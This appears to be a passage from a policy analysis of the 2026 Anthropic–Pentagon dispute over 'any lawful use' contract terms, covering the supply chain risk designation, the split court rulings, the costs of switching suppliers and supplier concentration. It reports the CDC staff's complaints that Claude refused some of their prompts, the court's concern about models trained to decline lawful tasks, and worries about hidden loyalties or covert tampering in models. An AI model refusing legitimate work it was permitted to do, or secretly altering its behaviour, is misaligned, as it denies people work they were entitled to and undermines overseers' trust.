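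But the NSA's access to Mythos was not secure. On June 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some of the agency could no longer use the newest version. If Anthropic cut off the access, that would be a sign that Anthropic had leverage over the government. If the Pentagon did, it was giving up a valuable tool to enforce its own ban. We would not expect either if the government and the developer had pooled their power.

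## What happens when a developer refuses the government's terms?

The dispute in which parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos began over an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the developer. Anthropic refused to sign such a term in February 2026. The government's response is better evidence about the four readings than anything in the contracts.

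### From a contract term to a ban

The Pentagon first asked Anthropic for the term in fall 2025, when the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for military users. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic now agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

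On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the request into a rule. In a memo section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei and Under Secretary Michael traded emails and draft contract language from early December until early March. Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered facts about Americans and use a model to assemble them into a file on each person. Only better law could remove this objection. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move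 to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

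Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts.

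The Pentagon did the paperwork afterward. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. On March 5, according to the district court, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

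Civilian agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic about weapons began complying within hours of Trump's post. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance, ended all its use of Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned the model.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

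OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The amendment allows OpenAI's models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claimed that its agreement protected limits much like Anthropic's, with no mass domestic surveillance and no use of the models to direct autonomous weapons.

The contract language OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes those standards as they stood at signing, so officials couldn't escape the limit by changing Pentagon policy later. Even so, the clause adds little to a promise to obey the rules, whereas Anthropic wanted to exclude a use that the rules might permit. OpenAI also pointed out that its models would run only in the cloud, which makes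 it hard to put one inside a drone, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone with a network connection.

OpenAI did better on surveillance, though not at first. Its original text mostly referred to existing law, which Amodei thought inadequate. In early March OpenAI added language that bars intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. This comes close to what Anthropic had asked for. Because the ban is limited to intentional use, it probably doesn't cover information about Americans that an agency picks up while watching foreigners. OpenAI's claim to have kept similar limits holds up fairly well on surveillance and poorly on weapons.

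Amodei was much harsher, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his opinion is weaker evidence than the contract text.

The comparison with OpenAI is also awkward for the government. If OpenAI's limits were really as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon must have punished Anthropic for something other than the strictness of its limits. The Pentagon's best answer is that the two companies' limits took different forms. OpenAI tied its main weapons limit to the government's own rules, so officials could accept it without deferring to a private company's judgment about which military operations are acceptable.

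Google and xAI have not published their terms for classified work. Both presumably accepted Hegseth's rule from January, though they may also have obtained conditions like OpenAI's.

If the state command reading is right, developers should start accepting terms they once rejected after seeing a competitor punished. The timing only partly fits. OpenAI signed within days of Hegseth's threat, and Google signed after the government had carried it out. But Google had dropped its promise not to build weapons a year earlier, and Hegseth told Amodei before any punishment that other vendors had no objection. Hegseth had an obvious reason to say this in a negotiation, but nobody has shown that the other developers wanted Anthropic's limits and gave them up out of fear.

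### The case for the Pentagon

Suppose a commander orders a lawful strike and the developer's restrictions prevent its software from helping. The commander answers to the president, who answers to voters, while the people who set the restrictions answer to a company's board. On this view, a developer that disagrees with the law on surveillance or weapons should try to persuade Congress to change it, as everyone else must.

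The America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, developed this argument in the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute says the military runs a risk whenever a supplier can cut off important technology or attach conditions to its use, even if that supplier would never sabotage anything. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made a narrower claim in a post that WFMD quoted. He said the military needs full access to Anthropic's models *if* it builds them into sensitive systems, which leaves a company free to stay out of those systems.

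Officials had some evidence for their worry. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael also said that at a negotiating session on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for an executive to answer the phone.

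Anthropic's training methods make a dispute over contract terms harder to resolve. The company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that include avoiding harm and respecting privacy. A developer that objects to a use may therefore prohibit it in the contract and also, deliberately or not, train its model to refuse it. The Pentagon could get the terms it wants and still receive a model that refuses some of the uses they allow.

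If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract with Anthropic, it would still have been buying products that other contractors were building with Claude. This is probably the best argument for a formal exclusion, which, unlike a decision not to renew, also covers subcontractors.

### Anthropic's reply

In his February 26 statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Before the ban, he assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation that had caused the most suspicion, which press reports identify as the capture of Maduro.

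Both limits had applied for as long as the military had used Claude. During that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, and it recorded no supply chain concern until March 2, 2026. The refusals at the CDC came from the ordinary commercial model, which the agency was using instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court record contains no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

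Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated the proposed phone call as an offer to make exceptions. Michael had described it in his memo as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Both descriptions are partly right. A ban with exceptions is looser than a ban without them, but Anthropic would have made the final decision on each exception, perhaps during a battle.

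The Pentagon had good reasons to prefer another supplier, but much weaker ones for calling Anthropic a security threat. Its own officials didn't act as though they believed the claim. The day after making it, they emailed Anthropic to say that a deal was close, which is hard to explain if they expected the company to sabotage weapons. Signing the "any lawful use" term wouldn't have reduced the danger of sabotage, since a contract would hardly stop a company willing to tamper secretly with a model.

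### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and the Pentagon applied it to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. Congress requires companies to challenge decisions under the newer law directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On March 9, Anthropic therefore filed cases in two courts, which could disagree without either overruling the other.

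| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Systems protected | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use, more broadly |
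| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave as their reason that they were weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during a war.

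Lin made her ruling final in August. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing protected speech, so she had to decide whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance" and "rhetoric". Private negotiations had stayed polite. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

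The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin wasn't persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers had written in their own filings that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "regardless of" what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. She reasoned that, if so, signing would not have protected the company from punishment, so its refusal to sign couldn't explain the punishment. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

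She also found that the Pentagon had ignored safeguards in the statute. The law required it to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees with no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

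Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and started from the broader wording of the 2018 law. He wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The dispute about the overseas operation, in his account, had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

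CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the majority concluded that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Neither word requires a bad motive. Katsas wrote that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, the law covers a developer that trains a model to decline certain tasks, because it is controlling how its product works so as to deny the customer a function.

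Anthropic can't alter a model after it is deployed, but that did not help its case. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the D.C. Circuit majority said the Pentagon can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without first studying every contractor's use of Claude.

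The law normally requires the government to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The Pentagon skipped this step, citing urgency. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the formal determination until March 19. The majority thought any error harmless because Anthropic later made its objections, and Hegseth rejected them on June 3. Lin had considered the same events under the Constitution and found no urgency, since the Pentagon decides when to install each new model. Her view is more convincing. The government also wanted Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat.

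The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Its argument, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests on the timeline. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of military AI in January 2026, and acted only after he rejected the term.

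Amodei rejected the terms and publicly criticized them in the same statement, so the timing doesn't show which of the two the government was reacting to. The majority is probably right that nothing would have happened to Anthropic if it had signed. But the refusal to sign explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why housing regulators had to stop as well or why defense contractors couldn't use Claude for unrelated work. Lin considered those broader actions, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law and said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower statute.

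Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate". In the statute it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Read that way, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what its product should not be used for, and Henderson did not think Congress meant the law to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of such limits. She therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment question.

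She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable is automatically a supply chain risk. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

The majority's reading has one advantage: it explains why Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law said "an adversary." Congress presumably meant something by the change, but Henderson can accept that the law covers Americans and still require deception. Her reading also lets the Pentagon drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, without letting it base a national security finding on an ordinary disagreement over terms, as the majority's does. The first President Bush appointed Henderson, so the judges did not simply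 divide by party.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts grant few such requests. Until the judges act, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law stands.

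### Declining to buy and punishing a seller

A government can respond to a refusal by declining to buy, as any customer may. This means stopping its own purchases, including purchases of other products that contain the developer's. It punishes the developer if it interferes with the developer's other business or imposes burdens beyond what it needs to protect itself. Punishment uses powers that only a state has, and it can frighten companies outside the dispute.

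| What officials did | Which it was | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Required "any lawful use" in Pentagon AI contracts | Declining to buy | It set terms for the Pentagon's own purchases |
| Threatened to use the Defense Production Act | Coercion | It would have forced Anthropic to sell |
| Ordered every agency to stop using Claude | Mostly punishment | It was permanent and covered agencies with no military role |
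| Barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic | Punishment | It reached work with no link to the government |
| Designated Anthropic under section 3252 | Punishment | It branded the company an adversary without evidence of planned sabotage |
| Excluded Claude under the 2018 law | Some of each | It covers Pentagon work only, but labels the company a security risk |
| Removed Claude and signed with its rivals | Declining to buy | Any dissatisfied customer might do it |

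The contractor ban is the clearest case. The government conceded in court that no statute authorized it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that the government's lawyers also narrowed the meaning of the section 3252 designation, giving an assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Yet Hegseth never withdrew his post, and at an early hearing the government refused to accept an order blocking the ban. In the weeks before Lin suspended the ban, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they worried about being associated with it, and a partner switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

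The exclusion that survived is harder to classify. The Pentagon is entitled to keep a product it distrusts out of its systems, and it can't do that if contractors may bring the product back in. But as Lawfare pointed out, the government needs no extraordinary powers "to break up with a vendor". It could have ended its agreement and written a ban on Claude into its other contracts. Officials instead chose a law that the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used, which had the same practical result but also attached a damaging label to Anthropic. Hegseth had already threatened Anthropic with that label to make it sign, so the label was at least partly a penalty.

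State command describes late February and March 2026 much better than routine procurement does, because Anthropic stood to lose far more than a contract. It describes the rest of the year less well. A judge suspended the broadest penalties within a month, Anthropic kept both of its limits, and White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei by April 17. The government's remaining power is narrower, but it is the one that matters most to a developer with a large defense business.

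### A request about cryptography

Governments can also put pressure on developers outside contracts. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate danger to the public.

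Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on December 5 with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This may not be an outright refusal, since the companies could have agreed to something privately, but publicly they gave the NSA less than it had reportedly asked for.

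There is a respectable reason for the request, which was neither a purchase nor a punishment. A method for breaking a widely used code could expose banks and hospitals before anyone could replace the code. But the NSA also breaks codes as part of its work, so if it controlled the research, it would be tempted to exploit weaknesses instead of reporting them, as it would be with early access to new models. Goldwasser (2026), a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure without slowing the research. She doubted that discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

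A request that companies can decline is much weaker evidence of state command than the February ban. The NSA's involvement makes the request more worrying, though, because the agency belongs to the Pentagon, which had just won a ruling that lets its secretary exclude a supplier over a disagreement about terms. OpenAI has more to lose from such an exclusion than Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are on the Pentagon's classified networks and Anthropic has already been excluded. Even so, OpenAI joined Anthropic, the company it had replaced, in signing a public statement that announced no pause.

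## How much money is involved, and who depends on whom?

A leading developer would lose very little of its income if the Pentagon stopped buying from it. Each 2025 agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average, and the Pentagon had visibly committed only $2 million. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure relayed by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that pace it would take in about $67 billion a year, and $100 million from the Pentagon would be about 0.15 percent of that.

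### The awards against each side's budget

The agreement mattered more when Anthropic signed it in July 2025, because the company was much smaller then. But even if the Pentagon had spent every dollar, the agreement would have provided only 2.5 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $4 billion a year.

The $100 million ceiling is less than 0.05 percent of annual revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It was less than one percent at OpenAI, whose revenue was already running at more than $10 billion a year in mid-2025. xAI may have been the exception, since it was the youngest of the four companies and had far fewer customers. If its sales were $1 billion a year, a fully used agreement would have been a tenth of its business. But xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites, so its owner has much more at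 stake with the Pentagon than an AI award.

The sums are just as small for the Pentagon. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) put the Pentagon's 2026 budget request at $961.6 billion. All four agreements together, at $400 million a year, would take about 0.04 percent of that.

These ceilings may not reflect what the Pentagon has since agreed to pay. WinBuzzer reported that officials gave no contract values for the classified-network agreements of May 2026. But even a contract worth $1 billion a year would be only about 1.5 percent of revenue for a company of Anthropic's present size.

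Palantir, by contrast, has earned more than half of its revenue from governments for most of its time as a public company. A break with the Pentagon would threaten the whole business, so Palantir can hardly refuse its main customer, even when its executives object to a request. Anthropic could refuse in February 2026 partly because it could easily afford to lose the contract. If defense work ever makes up a large part of a frontier developer's sales, refusing will be much harder, even if nobody threatens the company.

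### What the government can put at risk besides the contract

The government can also affect a developer's chip supply and its sales to other customers, which gives the government far more financial power over developers than the awards do.

Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic is the clearest example. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia works with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Read literally, the order would have made Nvidia choose between them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or 4,000 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. An official who could interrupt that supply would have much more leverage than one who could only cancel the agreement. The government later conceded that it had no legal authority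 for the order, but Anthropic couldn't count on that concession when deciding whether to refuse.

Anthropic warned investors about its fight with the Pentagon when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) adds that the prospectus mentions lost revenue and disruption to the business.

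Such warnings are weaker evidence than they seem. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, especially if they sell to the government. Shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a risk and things go wrong, so its lawyers have good reason to list any plausible risk.

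Sales figures are better evidence, and Anthropic seems to have coped well by that measure. Its revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the Pentagon was excluding it. Mowshowitz considers this slow for Anthropic, but he attributes it to disappointing models, an impressive OpenAI model and customers' concerns about how Fable retains data. He also reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for a very long court case.

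But in March a judge had suspended the contractor ban and the order to civilian agencies, so the third-quarter figures show that Anthropic could withstand a narrow exclusion from Pentagon work. They are little evidence of what would have happened if the whole February ban had stayed in force, or if the government had imposed it on a company with less cash.

The government can also intervene in the products a developer sells to the public. A restriction on one popular model could cost its developer more in a week than the Pentagon would pay it in two years. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the administration, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone investing in these companies should have expected the government to step in. He predicted that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later. He also worried about a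 "chilling effect" on research, because other developers might hesitate to release something powerful.

A developer would lose fairly little by refusing a defense or intelligence contract if only the contract were at stake. It has more to fear if it also considers its other customers, its chips and its next release, and those fears are more consistent with state command than with routine procurement.

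### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic. Until 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", as Vincent reported. If the Pentagon's only supplier had fallen behind its competitors, troops would have been stuck with worse AI. Michael said the leading model changes every month, or maybe every week.

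A customer's dependence on a supplier can be measured by how much money, time and performance it would lose by switching. The Pentagon has not said how much it spent on replacing Claude, but officials have said enough to estimate the time required.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump gives the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude |
| June 15 | 108 | At least two-thirds of AI workflows have moved, according to the Pentagon |
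| September 10 | 195 | "About 90%" of classified work has moved, according to Michael |
| September 30 | 215 | Michael's target for finishing |

The June figure comes from Fortune, which also quoted the Pentagon's promise that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because one covers "AI workflows" and the other covers classified work. If they do measure the same thing, the move slowed to less than half its earlier pace after mid-June, as one would expect if staff moved the easy systems first.

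Maven was among the easier cases because Palantir could attach a different model to its software without rebuilding the rest. Michael said that all the work in Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago", and WinBuzzer reported in early May that Palantir had pulled Claude from the Pentagon's platforms. If that report is right, the military's best-known targeting system changed models in about nine weeks, during a war. The last tenth of the work must have been elsewhere, perhaps in programs that staff had built directly around Claude.

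Michael said the move had "been great", and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either. He was not neutral, since he had written the memo calling Anthropic a risk. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a model it was removing. Still, if the replacements had been plainly worse, we would probably have heard more complaints from Maven's users by September.

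It isn't clear that the Pentagon finished on time. By October, it had probably replaced Claude in most of its classified work, with some difficult systems left over. Late that month, Toh and Mullins thought it "far from clear" that the military had stopped depending on Anthropic, and they doubted that it had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude from critical systems date from March, when the work had barely begun. Michael's figure is much more recent, although it comes from an official who wanted the move to look like a success.

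A supplier can win concessions only if the customer would rather grant them than leave. Officials might have paid Anthropic more or accepted a small change in terms to avoid a seven-month move away from the company, but they preferred the move to accepting its two limits.

Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and the military kept using Claude while it installed the replacements. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, its two limits had not affected any government mission. The seven months therefore reflect an orderly exit. If the military had lost its only frontier model overnight in the first week of the Iran war, the damage would have been much worse, and a less cooperative supplier might have exploited that.

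The next switch should be easier because the Pentagon now has several models approved for the same networks. Agents that carry out long tasks could make switching harder again, because they need more connections to other software than chatbots do. So could custom models such as OpenAI's Mission Models, which may have no close equivalent from another company.

### Eight companies, three established alternatives

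The Pentagon looked for more suppliers before it had replaced Claude. In April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small defense AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals, combatant commanders and wealthy investors. The Pentagon took a larger step on May 1, when it announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks.

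Eight companies signed agreements with the Pentagon. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's first release named seven, and it added Oracle a few hours later. *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (Washington Technology, 2026) and *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) both reported seven.

The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6 and the still more sensitive Impact Level 7. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's aim to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) says the Pentagon also wanted to avoid vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too costly. That was a sensible aim for any buyer after the trouble with Claude.

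However, the eight companies sell different things, and most of them could not have taken Claude's place.

| Company | What it mainly brings | Could its own model have replaced Claude in May 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models | Yes |
| Google | Frontier models and cloud services | Yes |
| SpaceX (through xAI) | Frontier models | Yes |
| Reflection | Models from a new startup | Not yet, since it had not publicly released one |
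| Nvidia | Chips, and some open-weight models | For some tasks |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Cloud services that run other companies' models | Mostly no |

The Pentagon thus gained three established alternatives to Claude, all from companies that had won large awards in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle give it more places to run those models, which protects it if one cloud fails but doesn't help if a model's developer refuses its terms. The Pentagon also signed with Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model, which suggests that it is either very keen on new competition or very confident in the startup's founders.

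### Why counting suppliers can mislead

Economists often measure concentration among suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index depends on both the number of suppliers and how evenly they split the market.

The shares in this table are illustrative because the Pentagon does not publish how much work each model does. The last column divides 10,000 by the index, which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index value.

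| Illustrative shares (percent) | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600 | 1.5 |
| 72, and seven suppliers with 4 each | 5,184 + 112 = 5,296 | 1.9 |
| Three equal shares | 3,333 | 3 |
| Eight equal shares | 1,250 | 8 |

The Pentagon could therefore be more dependent on a single company when it has eight suppliers than when it has three. Even three equal suppliers would be few by ordinary standards, since American competition authorities have treated a score above 1,800 as a sign of a highly concentrated market.

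How concentrated the 2025 awards look depends on what we count. The four companies had equal contract ceilings, so each had 25 percent of the potential money and the index was 2,500. If we instead count the frontier models running on classified networks at the start of 2026, Claude was the only one, so the index was 10,000. The Pentagon therefore had only one option for its most sensitive work, although the contract announcements alone would have suggested four.

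Shares also don't show dependence on companies further down the chain. If three developers' models all reach the user through Maven, the index for models might be 3,333 while the index for targeting software is close to 10,000. Toh and Mullins argue that the deeper dependence is on whoever manages the data that the models draw on, and Maven holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web. They also point to a report about a Navy cloud system that cannot be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt, which is harder than swapping one language model for another.

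Having more suppliers can either reduce or increase the concentration of power. It reduces each developer's leverage over the military, which can go elsewhere for anything one developer withholds. It also makes it harder for one company to influence the whole military through a hidden loyalty in its model. But it gives the government more leverage over any developer that objects to a particular use of its models.

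Suppose officials want to use AI for something abusive, and each developer has an even chance of refusing. If there is only one developer, the project is blocked half the time. If there are three and they decide independently, it is blocked only when all three refuse, which happens one time in eight. These odds are invented, but adding developers makes a block less likely whenever officials need only one willing supplier and each developer has some chance of agreeing.

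Developers don't decide independently. Public outrage or a clear court ruling could lead all three to refuse at once, and having several suppliers would not help officials then. But fear discourages refusal. A developer that has watched the government exclude Anthropic, and knows that two competitors are ready to take over its work, has less reason to think refusing would achieve anything.

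## Who checks the use of AI when the rules are set by contract?

A developer that is afraid to refuse the Pentagon can still try to write limits into its contract. Congress has passed few laws on military AI, so many of the rules are now in such contracts. Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. She thinks it is far too weak for questions as large as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting.

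Officials and companies negotiate contracts in private and can amend them whenever both sides agree. These contracts bind only the parties that sign them, whereas a statute is debated publicly in Congress and applies to everyone until Congress changes it. OpenAI and the government negotiated and amended their agreement for classified networks in about a week. The initial negotiation took a few days, and Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees then signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By March 2, Altman had announced tighter surveillance terms in a post on X. The backlash, rather than formal legal review, produced these better terms, and the parties could loosen them just as quickly.

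The Constitution and the surveillance statutes also bind the government, whatever a contract contains. Tillipman accepts this, but objects that officials and suppliers are working out between themselves how those older laws apply to AI. The contracts therefore matter most where the law is incomplete or out of date, as Amodei thought it was on surveillance.

The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its requirements can become de facto rules for the whole industry, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* pointed out. By March 2026 the General Services Administration had drafted a similar "any lawful" clause for civilian purchases, which would extend a dispute about weapons and spying to agencies that handle taxes and benefits. The draft would also forbid AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

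### How the buying route changes a developer's rights

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman says contractors limit how the government uses their products "all the time", though much of the argument about Anthropic assumed this was new. How much they can restrict use depends partly on how the government buys the product.

| Buying route | Where the terms start | What limits a developer can keep |
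|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | The seller's standard terms | Its usual usage policy, unless it agrees to change it |
| Add-on to an existing software license | The existing license | Usually the standard limits, because changing them means reopening the whole deal |
| Order under a GSA master agreement | The terms GSA negotiated | Whatever GSA accepted, which the ordering agency generally can't override |
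| Traditional negotiated contract | Bargaining in which the agency has wide latitude | What it can win in a slow, formal process |
| Other transaction agreement | A nearly blank page | Whatever both sides agree |
| Sale through a contractor or reseller | Separate contracts between each pair of parties | What its contract with the middleman requires and the middleman passes on |

The Pentagon's "commercial-first approach" favors purchases in which the seller's restrictions apply by default, but Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule removes those restrictions. Normal procurement law entitled him to ask for their removal and Anthropic to decline.

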